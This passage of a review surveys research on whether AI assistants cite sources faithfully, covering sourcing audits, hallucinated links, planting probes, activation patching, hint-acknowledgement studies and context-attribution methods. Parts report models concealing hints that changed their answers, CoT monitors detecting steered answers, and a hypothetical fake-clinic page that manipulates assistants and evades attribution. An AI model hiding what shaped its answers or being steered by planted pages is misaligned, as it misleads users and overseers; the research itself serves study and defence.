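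Sourcing was the most common serious problem, and the journalists found it in 31% of answers. In these answers, the cited page did not support the claim, the answer gave no source, or nobody could verify what the answer said about its sources. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. These figures count answers with at least one serious sourcing problem, so they are not comparable with precision, which counts individual citations.

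One of Gemini's answers combined several faults. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Radio France segment but linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The segment was real but satirical, and Gemini presented it as news. A reader who followed the link would have discovered the mismatch but not the more important fact that the information came from satire.

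Two features of the study may have raised the error rates. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely add this, and it could push an assistant to credit a broadcaster with things it never reported. The judges were also journalists at organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU used the report to call for more regulation. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer, but it couldn't prevent the journalists from being strict with all four. The assistants also showed signs of improvement, as the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%.

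### Links that lead nowhere

Readers can't check a cited source if its link is dead. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited addresses work and, if not, whether they ever did. Their program requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They classed a dead address as *stale* if it had an archived copy, meaning that a real page had gone offline, and as *hallucinated* if it had none.

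The paper's abstract gives a total of about 221,000 addresses, but the counts for individual models add up to about 191,000. Most of these, 168,021, came from three models answering questions written by experts in 32 fields. Links failed 9.4% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate rose to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where readers may most need to check sources.

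The remaining addresses came from ten older systems:

| System | Failed links | Of which hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 7.4% |
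| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 5.4% | 4.6% |

(Both columns are percentages of all the links from that system.)

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% versus 4.8%). But the difference mainly reflects Gemini's results, since Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the search models.

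Every failed link from the four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models was classed as hallucinated rather than stale, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote an address that looked right instead of copying one from their search results. About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which fits a system that did retrieve pages, but from an out-of-date index.

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds. The rates could be too high in one respect, because a real page that vanished before the Wayback Machine saved it would count as hallucinated. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote but expect other parts of their method to outweigh this effect.

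Dead links are probably the easiest citation problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Most of the unclassified links in a sample were live. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

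A model that replaces a dead link may choose the new page because it loads and seems to match the sentence. The new link gives the reader a page to check, but it may be no better than the dead one as a record of where the answer came from.

A working link can also lead to the wrong copy of a page. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* tested ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini, and found that the tools invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles. A faithful copy would pass an audit that checks whether the cited page supports the claim, but it hides the original publisher from the reader, and whoever runs the copying site could alter the text.

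### The credibility of cited pages

An assistant can cite accurately and still rely on bad sources, so Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues measured support and credibility together in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from five topics that attract misinformation. They broke each answer into small units, checked each unit against the cited evidence, and recorded whether the supporting source was credible. Precision and recall alone would not distinguish an answer supported by reliable pages from one supported only by unreliable pages. Perplexity's sources were the most credible of the four.

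That ranking may not apply to everyday questions about products or health, where the unreliable pages are more likely to be advertising than political misinformation. A publisher's credibility is also only a rough guide to whether a page is suitable. Radio France is a reputable broadcaster, but its satirical segment was a bad source for a news answer. In medicine, *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends also checking a source's age, study design, population and institutional authority. Few readers could check these for every link, and an automated judge that only compares sentences with pages does not assess them.

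A planted page can pass most of these tests. Suppose an assistant states that a clinic ranks a certain pill first for tiredness, and cites a fake clinic review created by the pill's manufacturer. The link works, and the page is on topic and contains the ranking, so precision and recall are both 100%. A credibility check might catch the page, but only if the rater discovers that the clinic is fake or refuses to trust sites with no track record. Strictly refusing such sites would also exclude honest new ones.

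## Experiments on whether models used the sources they cite

To test whether a model used a source it cites, experimenters change the model's input and compare its answers and citations before and after. Checking whether cited pages support an answer cannot detect post-rationalised citations, which the model adds to an answer it reached without using the source.

### The planting probe

The main test of this kind tempts a model to cite a passage that contains its own words. Khan and Bhuyan, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, run it in three steps:

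1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The experimenters copy a few words from one sentence of the answer and paste them onto the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers the same question again, and the experimenters check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

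In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the context and supported the answer.

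This test leaves the real evidence unchanged, unlike the one that replaces "Berlin" with "Hamburg". It relies on the principle that adding irrelevant material should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. A citation that moves to a passage because of four pasted words is a poor guide to where the answer came from.

### Results for Command R+

The probe originated with Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper that defined faithful citation. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They planted phrases from the model's answers in three kinds of document:

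| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in new answer | Model cited the document for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

(The rate is the fourth column divided by the third.)

One of the random documents was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ had answered "Carl Weathers" when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, citing documents 1 and 2. The experimenters added the actor's name to the Nixon text, which then broke off mid-sentence. The model cited the Nixon text as a third source for the answer.

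The much lower rate for random documents suggests that Command R+ usually cited a document only if it contained the right words and was on a related topic.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted documents had accidentally become real evidence. They took the cases where the model had cited a planted document and gave it only that document. It reproduced the original phrase in 14–21% of these cases, compared with roughly 30–40% when it received documents it had originally cited. Most planted documents therefore probably did not contain enough information to answer the question. But the low rate for the original documents shows that the answers changed easily when the context did, so some citations might have changed for the same reason, regardless of the planted words.

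### A control for the probe

Khan and Bhuyan dealt with this by measuring how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words. They subtracted one rate from the other:

Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

For relevant but uncited passages, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model did not cite that passage for that sentence in its original answer. Because the model always chose the most probable next token, the same input produced the same output. For random passages, the experimenters had swapped in a new passage as well as planting words, so they ran the control separately. Without the planted words, models cited the new passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

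The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The control rate was 100%, because the experimenters deliberately chose passages that the answer already cited. After planting, 79–90% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B cited the altered passage somewhere, so planting made the model less likely to cite it. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only the citation on the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11–20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked at the citation for the particular statement, so citations elsewhere in the answer do not explain their 55%.

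Khan and Bhuyan's main results are for relevant but uncited passages. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents that other teams had trained from it:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

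The first three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan say that about one citation in seven across them is unfaithful. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. RAGTruth uses ordinary web text and has longer answers. Either difference might explain its much lower rate, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Training for correct answers

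The three agents learned to search and answer through reinforcement learning. A program compared each agent's final answer with a reference answer and rewarded a match. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search. None of these rewards depended on which passage the agent cited, so a wrong citation did not reduce them.

No agent cited its sources detectably more faithfully than the model it started from. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

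The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. That is large compared with the starting rates, since it would have halved the rate on Natural Questions. The experiment could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 10%. It is good evidence that this kind of training does not come close to solving the problem, but not that the training has no effect.

The agents had also learned to run several searches, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Search-R1 might cite differently when it can look for its own evidence.

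Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the probe to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words, which would at least make citations affect the reward. But a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore fragments at the end of a passage, and still answer from memory and choose a matching source afterwards.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

It would be easy to conclude from the two studies that Command R+ is four times as likely as Qwen2.5-7B to cite a passage it did not use. But the experiments differed in several ways besides the model:

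| | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Specifically for cited answers | General instructions |
| Citations allowed | Several per statement | One per sentence |
| Planted words | The cited phrase, typically about four tokens | The four consecutive words with the most characters |
| Cases counted | Only those where the phrase reappeared | All |
| Rate for relevant, uncited passages on Natural Questions | 57% | 14.0% |

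The limit on citations could explain much of the gap. Command R+ could add the planted document to its existing list, as it did with the Nixon speech, but Qwen2.5-7B had to replace its original citation with the planted passage, which is a much bigger change.

The planted words also differed, because "Carl Weathers" is the complete answer to the question about *Rocky*, while "Heath Ledger plays the" is a fragment chosen by counting characters.

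Filtering also raised the rate for Command R+. Wallat and colleagues discarded cases where the phrase did not reappear, because they could not compare citations for a statement the model no longer made. If those cases counted as failures to cite the planted document, the rate would fall from 57% to 39%. Khan and Bhuyan object to the filter because the phrase often reappears without being planted, as it did in 60–74% of answers in their control runs.

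Both figures measure how often a citation moves to a passage that has had phrases from the model's answer copied into it. Retrieved passages are not normally altered this way, so the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful could be lower than either figure. It could also be higher, because a citation that stays in place may still be post-rationalised.

### Obeying the prompt

A model that cites the planted passage might just be following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan instructed the model to answer using only the numbered passages and to end each sentence with one citation. The altered passage contains words from the answer, so citing it could be a way of following those instructions. Khan and Bhuyan concede this and say that checking a sample of cases by hand would show how often each interpretation applies, but they have not done so.

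The objection is more convincing for some cases than for others. Passage 4 was about the Joker, and a reader could guess how to complete "Heath Ledger plays the". But a reader could not learn who played Apollo Creed from a Nixon speech that breaks off after an actor's name. Obedience also does not explain why Qwen2.5-7B would switch away from passage 1, which contained the whole fact. The position of the words might explain it, since the experimenters always put them at the end of the passage and models may give extra weight to text there.

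It is also hard to call these citations unfaithful, because the planted words were in the context when the model wrote its second answer and may have influenced it. The first answer shows only that the model did not need them.

Under either interpretation, though, the effect on a reader is much the same. Someone who opens passage 4 will find the familiar words and may feel reassured, even though the model could already answer the question without them. If models tend to cite passages with matching wording, an assistant that relied on the fake clinic review might instead cite a similarly worded hospital page. The planting experiments make this plausible but do not test it, because they start with a correct answer and measure only where the citation goes.

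### What happens inside a model when it cites

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a model that control citations. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" The model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated fact that had a similar sentence structure. The model was instructed to add the citation "[1]" only if the document was relevant.

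The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other. They then measured whether the model became more likely to continue with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop. Their score is

(patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

where each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one component's numbers into the unrelated run raises it to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that component restored half of the difference.

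No single component determined whether the model cited a source. A processing block in the first layer acted on the word "Uganda" in the document, and information from there then passed to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the internal numbers at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. These numbers seem to mark that the same name also appears in the document.

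Many components in layers 10–20 then contributed to the citation behaviour. Disrupting one of the attention heads, which move information between words, removed more than 60% of that behaviour. But restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%, so several conditions probably have to hold before the model cites. Later components raised the probability of the citation bracket.

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal numbers at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive for its citation, although they should matter a lot if the model cites a document because it took the answer from it. The researchers conclude that citations rely heavily on shallow cues, especially whether the document and the question name the same thing, and that the model may decide to cite in parallel with writing the answer.

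They also tested the components by adjusting their strength. Increasing it by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out. Reducing the strength of a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. This is good evidence that the components affect citing. The effect was much weaker with several documents, where the 20% increase raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

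The evidence for shallow matching is weaker than the evidence that these components matter. The relevant document contained both the name "Uganda" and the fact about its capital, and the unrelated document contained neither. A model that checked carefully for the fact would also need to notice the name, so comparing the two documents cannot show that the name was enough. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have been a better test. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they cannot show that answering and citing are separate processes.

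### Hints that change a model's answer

A citation is a model's report of what went into its answer. Experiments with hints test such reports more directly. The experimenter first shows that a hint changed the answer, and then checks whether the model mentions the hint. Most of these experiments use reasoning models, which write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before the answer that users see.

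Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The six types of hint came from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). According to Young, the paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

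Young's own tests produced higher rates of acknowledgement. Across 12 open models and 10,276 changed answers, the traces acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presenting the answer as one the model had given before.

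The figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. Grading the same traces in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%.

Users mostly see the final answer, though, and models mentioned the hints there much less often. In a rougher check based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in none of its answers. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A more mundane explanation is that the model was prompted to select an option, not to say what had influenced it.

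### Misleading medical evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a similar test on two open models and GPT-5.4, a commercial model from March 2026. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that favoured a wrong option. In the other, it asserted that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion.

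On a subset of 1,153 questions, the researchers checked whether the model's response mentioned the misleading sentence. GPT-5.4 did not mention the fabricated claim in 52% of responses and did not mention the assertion in 87%. These percentages include responses where the model did not follow the sentence and had little reason to discuss it. Among responses that didn't mention the sentence, only 2% had followed the fabricated claim, but 61% had followed the assertion. Multiplying these figures shows that the model followed the sentence without mentioning it in about 1% of all responses with the fabricated claim and 53% of those with the assertion.

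This is encouraging for source disclosure, because a retrieved passage usually looks more like a clinical claim than a bare instruction to choose option B. When fabricated evidence misled GPT-5.4, the evidence nearly always appeared in the response. But a response counted as mentioning the claim if it repeated or paraphrased it, even without saying where the claim came from. A patient might therefore read a false claim with no sign that it had an unusual source.

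The assertion's effect also depended on its stated source. It raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points when attributed to an authority, but by only 4 points when attributed to the patient. Discounting weak sources gives a model some protection against manipulation, but a fake clinic could exploit the weight the model gives to authorities.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then asked a second model, the monitor, to identify the steered answers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, the monitor caught 78% of steered ones when it could read the reasoning trace of GPT-OSS-120B. When it could read only a model's response, it caught at most 32%. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers wrote the monitor's guidance using the same data. Still, the gap suggests that some evidence of steering appears in the trace but not in the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic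 and Google do not show users the full traces of their leading models.

### Inputs that arrive through a tool

In the experiments above, the hint was part of the question, but retrieved documents usually reach a model through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning, followed by a question on which people disagree. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

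When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning trace stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, traces included this statement less often when the information came from a tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Answers that followed the preference without a stated decision also made up a larger share of all cases tested when the information came from a tool, by 3 to 21 points.

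Gema and colleagues then tried something close to a disclosure rule by instructing each model to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how each source shaped its answer. This narrowed the gap in openness between tool outputs and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven models, including all three sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about information in the user's message rather than more open about the tool's output.

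An instruction to disclose sources therefore isn't a reliable way to make a model report what influenced it. The experiment used preferences, however, and tailoring an answer to someone's politics is different from taking a fact from a web page. Gema and colleagues also set a high standard, since a model could mention the information in its trace and still fail if it didn't state its decision to use that information. Models might do better if they only had to name a page.

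### Small open models and current assistants

The planting and patching experiments used models with 7, 8 and 104 billion parameters, and the largest dates from 2024. None used a current commercial assistant, so rates such as 14% or 57% may not hold for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The problem may still affect larger models. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, and Gema and colleagues found the gap between tools and user messages in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Larger models also tend to retain more facts from training, so they have more chances to answer from memory and cite a matching page. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning, cautions that legal citations from language models are not sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning.

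However, commercial assistants often produce citations differently. Qwen2.5-7B typed a number in brackets, whereas Anthropic's citation feature returns a quotation from the document. If a model cited a planted fragment through such a feature, the reader might see the fragment and realise it did not support the answer. Assistants also work mainly with web pages, and the lowest rate in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment came from web text.

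Outsiders could test whether commercial models use the sources they cite by running the planting probe on them. The probe requires only a way to supply documents and read the answers, which developers' interfaces already provide, and Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study on free cloud hardware. Activation patching requires access to a model's internal numbers, so only the company behind a closed model, or someone it gives access, could repeat van Dort and Heuss's experiment on that model.

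## Methods that measure which passages shaped an answer

The planting probe tests how a model tends to cite, but it can't show which passages shaped a particular answer. *Context attribution* is meant to do this by scoring each passage in the context for its effect on that answer. An assistant could show these scores next to its citations or use them to decide which sources to cite.

### Removing one passage at a time

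The simplest method is *leave-one-out* ablation. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The software calculates this with the full context, removes one passage, and calculates it again for the same answer. If *C* is the context, *Q* the question, *R* the answer and *sᵢ* one of the passages, then

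score(*sᵢ*) = log P(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log P(*R* | *C* without *sᵢ*, *Q*)

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability. A positive score means the passage made the answer more likely, and zero means removing it did not change the answer's probability. Scoring 20 passages takes 20 extra runs of the model.

Leave-one-out can miss passages that repeat each other. Suppose the manufacturer posts its fake clinic review on two websites and an assistant retrieves both copies. The probability that it recommends the pill is 0.95 with either copy or both, and 0.20 with neither. Using plain probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple, each copy's score is

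0.95 − 0.95 = 0

The two copies together raised the probability by 0.75, but a disclosure based on leave-one-out would list neither. A manipulator could keep a page out of the disclosure just by publishing it twice.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, avoids this. It adds the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each passage contributes:

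| Order | Copy A adds | Copy B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| B, then A | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The two scores add up to 0.75, the full effect of the review. For *N* passages, the general formula is

φ(*z*) = (1/*N*) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *z*) − *v*(*S*)] / (*N* − 1 choose |*S*|)

where *v*(*S*) is the answer's probability when the context contains only the set of passages *S*, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *z*. Calculating it exactly requires a run for every combination of passages, which for 20 passages is more than a million.

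Shapley values can also be the same in cases that leave-one-out distinguishes. Suppose that two passages work only as a pair, so the probability is 0.95 with both and 0.20 otherwise. Each passage adds nothing when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.375, the same as for the duplicates. Leave-one-out gives each passage 0.75. Deleting either page would undo the recommendation here, whereas deleting one of the duplicates would not.

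### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to estimate the effects of many sources from a few dozen runs, and much of the later work builds on theirs or compares itself with it. The algorithm works like this:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of them, giving each sentence an even chance of staying, and delete the rest.
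3. Calculate the probability *p* of the original answer from what remains, and convert it to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
6. Use each sentence's weight in that model as its score.

The fitted model is a *surrogate*, a simple stand-in for the language model's behaviour. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities do, because they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which is appropriate if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. A surrogate fitted to only 32 runs traced the answer mainly to two of those sentences.

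The surrogate assumes that the effects of different sentences add up, but the effects of duplicates don't. If we fit a linear model to the four possible combinations of the fake reviews, without the LASSO penalty, each copy gets a weight of 2.17, so neither disappears. But the model puts the probability of the recommendation without either copy at 0.42 instead of the actual 0.20, because it can't represent that the second copy adds nothing to the first.

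Influence scores can also help check facts, because a claim is probably wrong if the sentences that produced it don't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to judge whether its own answers to 2,000 questions were correct. It did much better when shown only the highest-scoring sentences than when shown the whole context.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, score sentences without a surrogate, by measuring how far the model's predictions diverge.

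### How researchers test the scores

Researchers cannot directly observe a passage's true influence, so they check whether the scores predict how the answer changes when they delete passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two now-standard tests.

The *top-k log-probability drop* deletes the *k* highest-scoring sources and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

drop = log P(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log P(*R* | *C* without the top *k*, *Q*)

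A bigger drop means the method found more important sources. With the duplicate reviews, the drop for *k* = 1 is zero whichever source a method ranks first. For *k* = 2, the drop is log(0.95 / 0.20) = 1.56 if the method ranks the two copies at the top. The *k* = 1 test therefore fails to detect the influence of duplicated sources, as leave-one-out does.

To compute the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), researchers instead delete random sets of sources. For each set, they add up the method's scores for the remaining sources and measure the answer's actual probability. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and probabilities. It is 1 for a method that orders every deletion correctly and about 0 for a useless one.

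Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They used up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN/DailyMail (news summaries). With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention weights, gradients and text similarity.

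### Gradients and attention

Other methods look inside the model instead of deleting passages. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents one called MIRAGE. It first compares the model's predictions for each word of the answer with and without the retrieved documents, and keeps the words whose predictions change a lot. For each of these words, it finds the word the model would have written without the documents. It then calculates a *gradient*, which measures how much a tiny change to each word in the documents would affect how likely the model is to write one word rather than the other. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the most influential words.

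MIRAGE would probably cite no passage when an answer names Berlin as the capital of Germany, because a model predicts "Berlin" just as confidently without documents. This could help it avoid some post-rationalised citations. It also replaces dozens of ablations with one comparison and a gradient calculation for each selected word. But it requires access to the model's weights and assumes that the effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of removing a passage.

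Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements on 1,144 examples in five languages, using answers from a small multilingual model. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time after tuning on 142 labelled examples, and 83.4% without tuning. A separate model that checks whether documents support an answer, used with machine translation, reached 84.2%. The annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so these figures are weak evidence of how well MIRAGE measures influence. A document can support an answer that the model gave from memory, and a perfect measure of influence would then disagree with the annotators.

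Gradient methods have improved since then. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested new ones on six models and two datasets in *Jacobian Scopes*. Two of their methods beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also measures curvature (how the gradient changes), which should help when the effect of a tiny change poorly predicts the effect of a large one. It takes more time and memory and is less efficient on long texts, so it isn't well suited to an assistant that reads many web pages.

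Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, because a model calculates them anyway. Averaging them worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. To make them more dependable, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) runs ablations on a set of training examples, learns a coefficient for each attention head, and reuses those coefficients on new answers. The resulting scores were about as reliable as those from running ablations on every answer, and took far less computation. This works only if the heads that mattered in the training examples also matter for new questions.

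### Three ways to reduce the number of runs

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact Shapley values quickly by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. The predictor stores every token in the context with a numerical representation of the text just before it. To explain a word in the answer, it finds the stored text most similar to the text leading up to that word, and predicts the token that followed the stored text. Shapley values are easy to calculate for this kind of predictor.

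On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people have marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley picked the right passage 92.5% of the time for Llama-3-8B, compared with 83.9% for a method based on similar hidden states. But the Shapley values describe the simple predictor, and the language model might have worked differently. In addition, a token in the context can receive a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. TokenShapley is therefore good at finding where a number or name came from, but it would miss slanted product copy that influenced the tone of a comparison without supplying any of its words.

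Another approach is to choose the ablations more cleverly. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use a technique for problems like finding the best slot machine without wasting too many coins. Their method, CAMAB, estimates each sentence's weight and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a plausible weight for every sentence, runs the model on only the sentences with positive draws, and updates its estimates. It soon uses most of its runs to test combinations that look promising.

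With 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, deleting CAMAB's top sentence lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.521. The drop was 0.475 for SHAP, a standard way to approximate Shapley values, and 0.429 for ContextCite. On CNN/DailyMail, CAMAB and SHAP were almost tied. The comparison slightly favours CAMAB and SHAP because they estimated effects on log-probability, which the test measures, whereas ContextCite used log-odds. CAMAB assumes that effects add up, and Pan and colleagues warn that it can settle on a mediocre solution if it stops exploring too early.

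*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. The method gives each token in the context a setting from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed), and raising the setting fades the token out of the model's attention. The gradient shows how the answer's log-probability responds to a small change in each setting. To estimate the effect of removing a token completely, the algorithm moves all the settings in random directions and measures how the gradient changes. It calculates the effect exactly for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

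The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the length of the context. For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, so even after multiplying by an unknown constant, the method could be much cheaper than leave-one-out on 100,000 tokens. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

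The guarantee depends on *stability*, meaning that successive corrections to the straight-line estimate must shrink quickly. There is little evidence so far that this happens in real models. Liaw and colleagues gave the very small model Llama-3.2-1B 12 short passages and asked what colour a certain coating turns when heated. Only the seventh passage contained the answer, and removing it had by far the largest effect. They measured that passage's effect exactly and used their method on the other 11. For those 11, the straight-line term was the largest, and each of the three corrections they measured was smaller than the one before. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that with 12 passages, it may be quicker to remove each one in turn. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, even an accurate estimate would give both copies of the fake review a score of zero.

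### When the model already knows the answer

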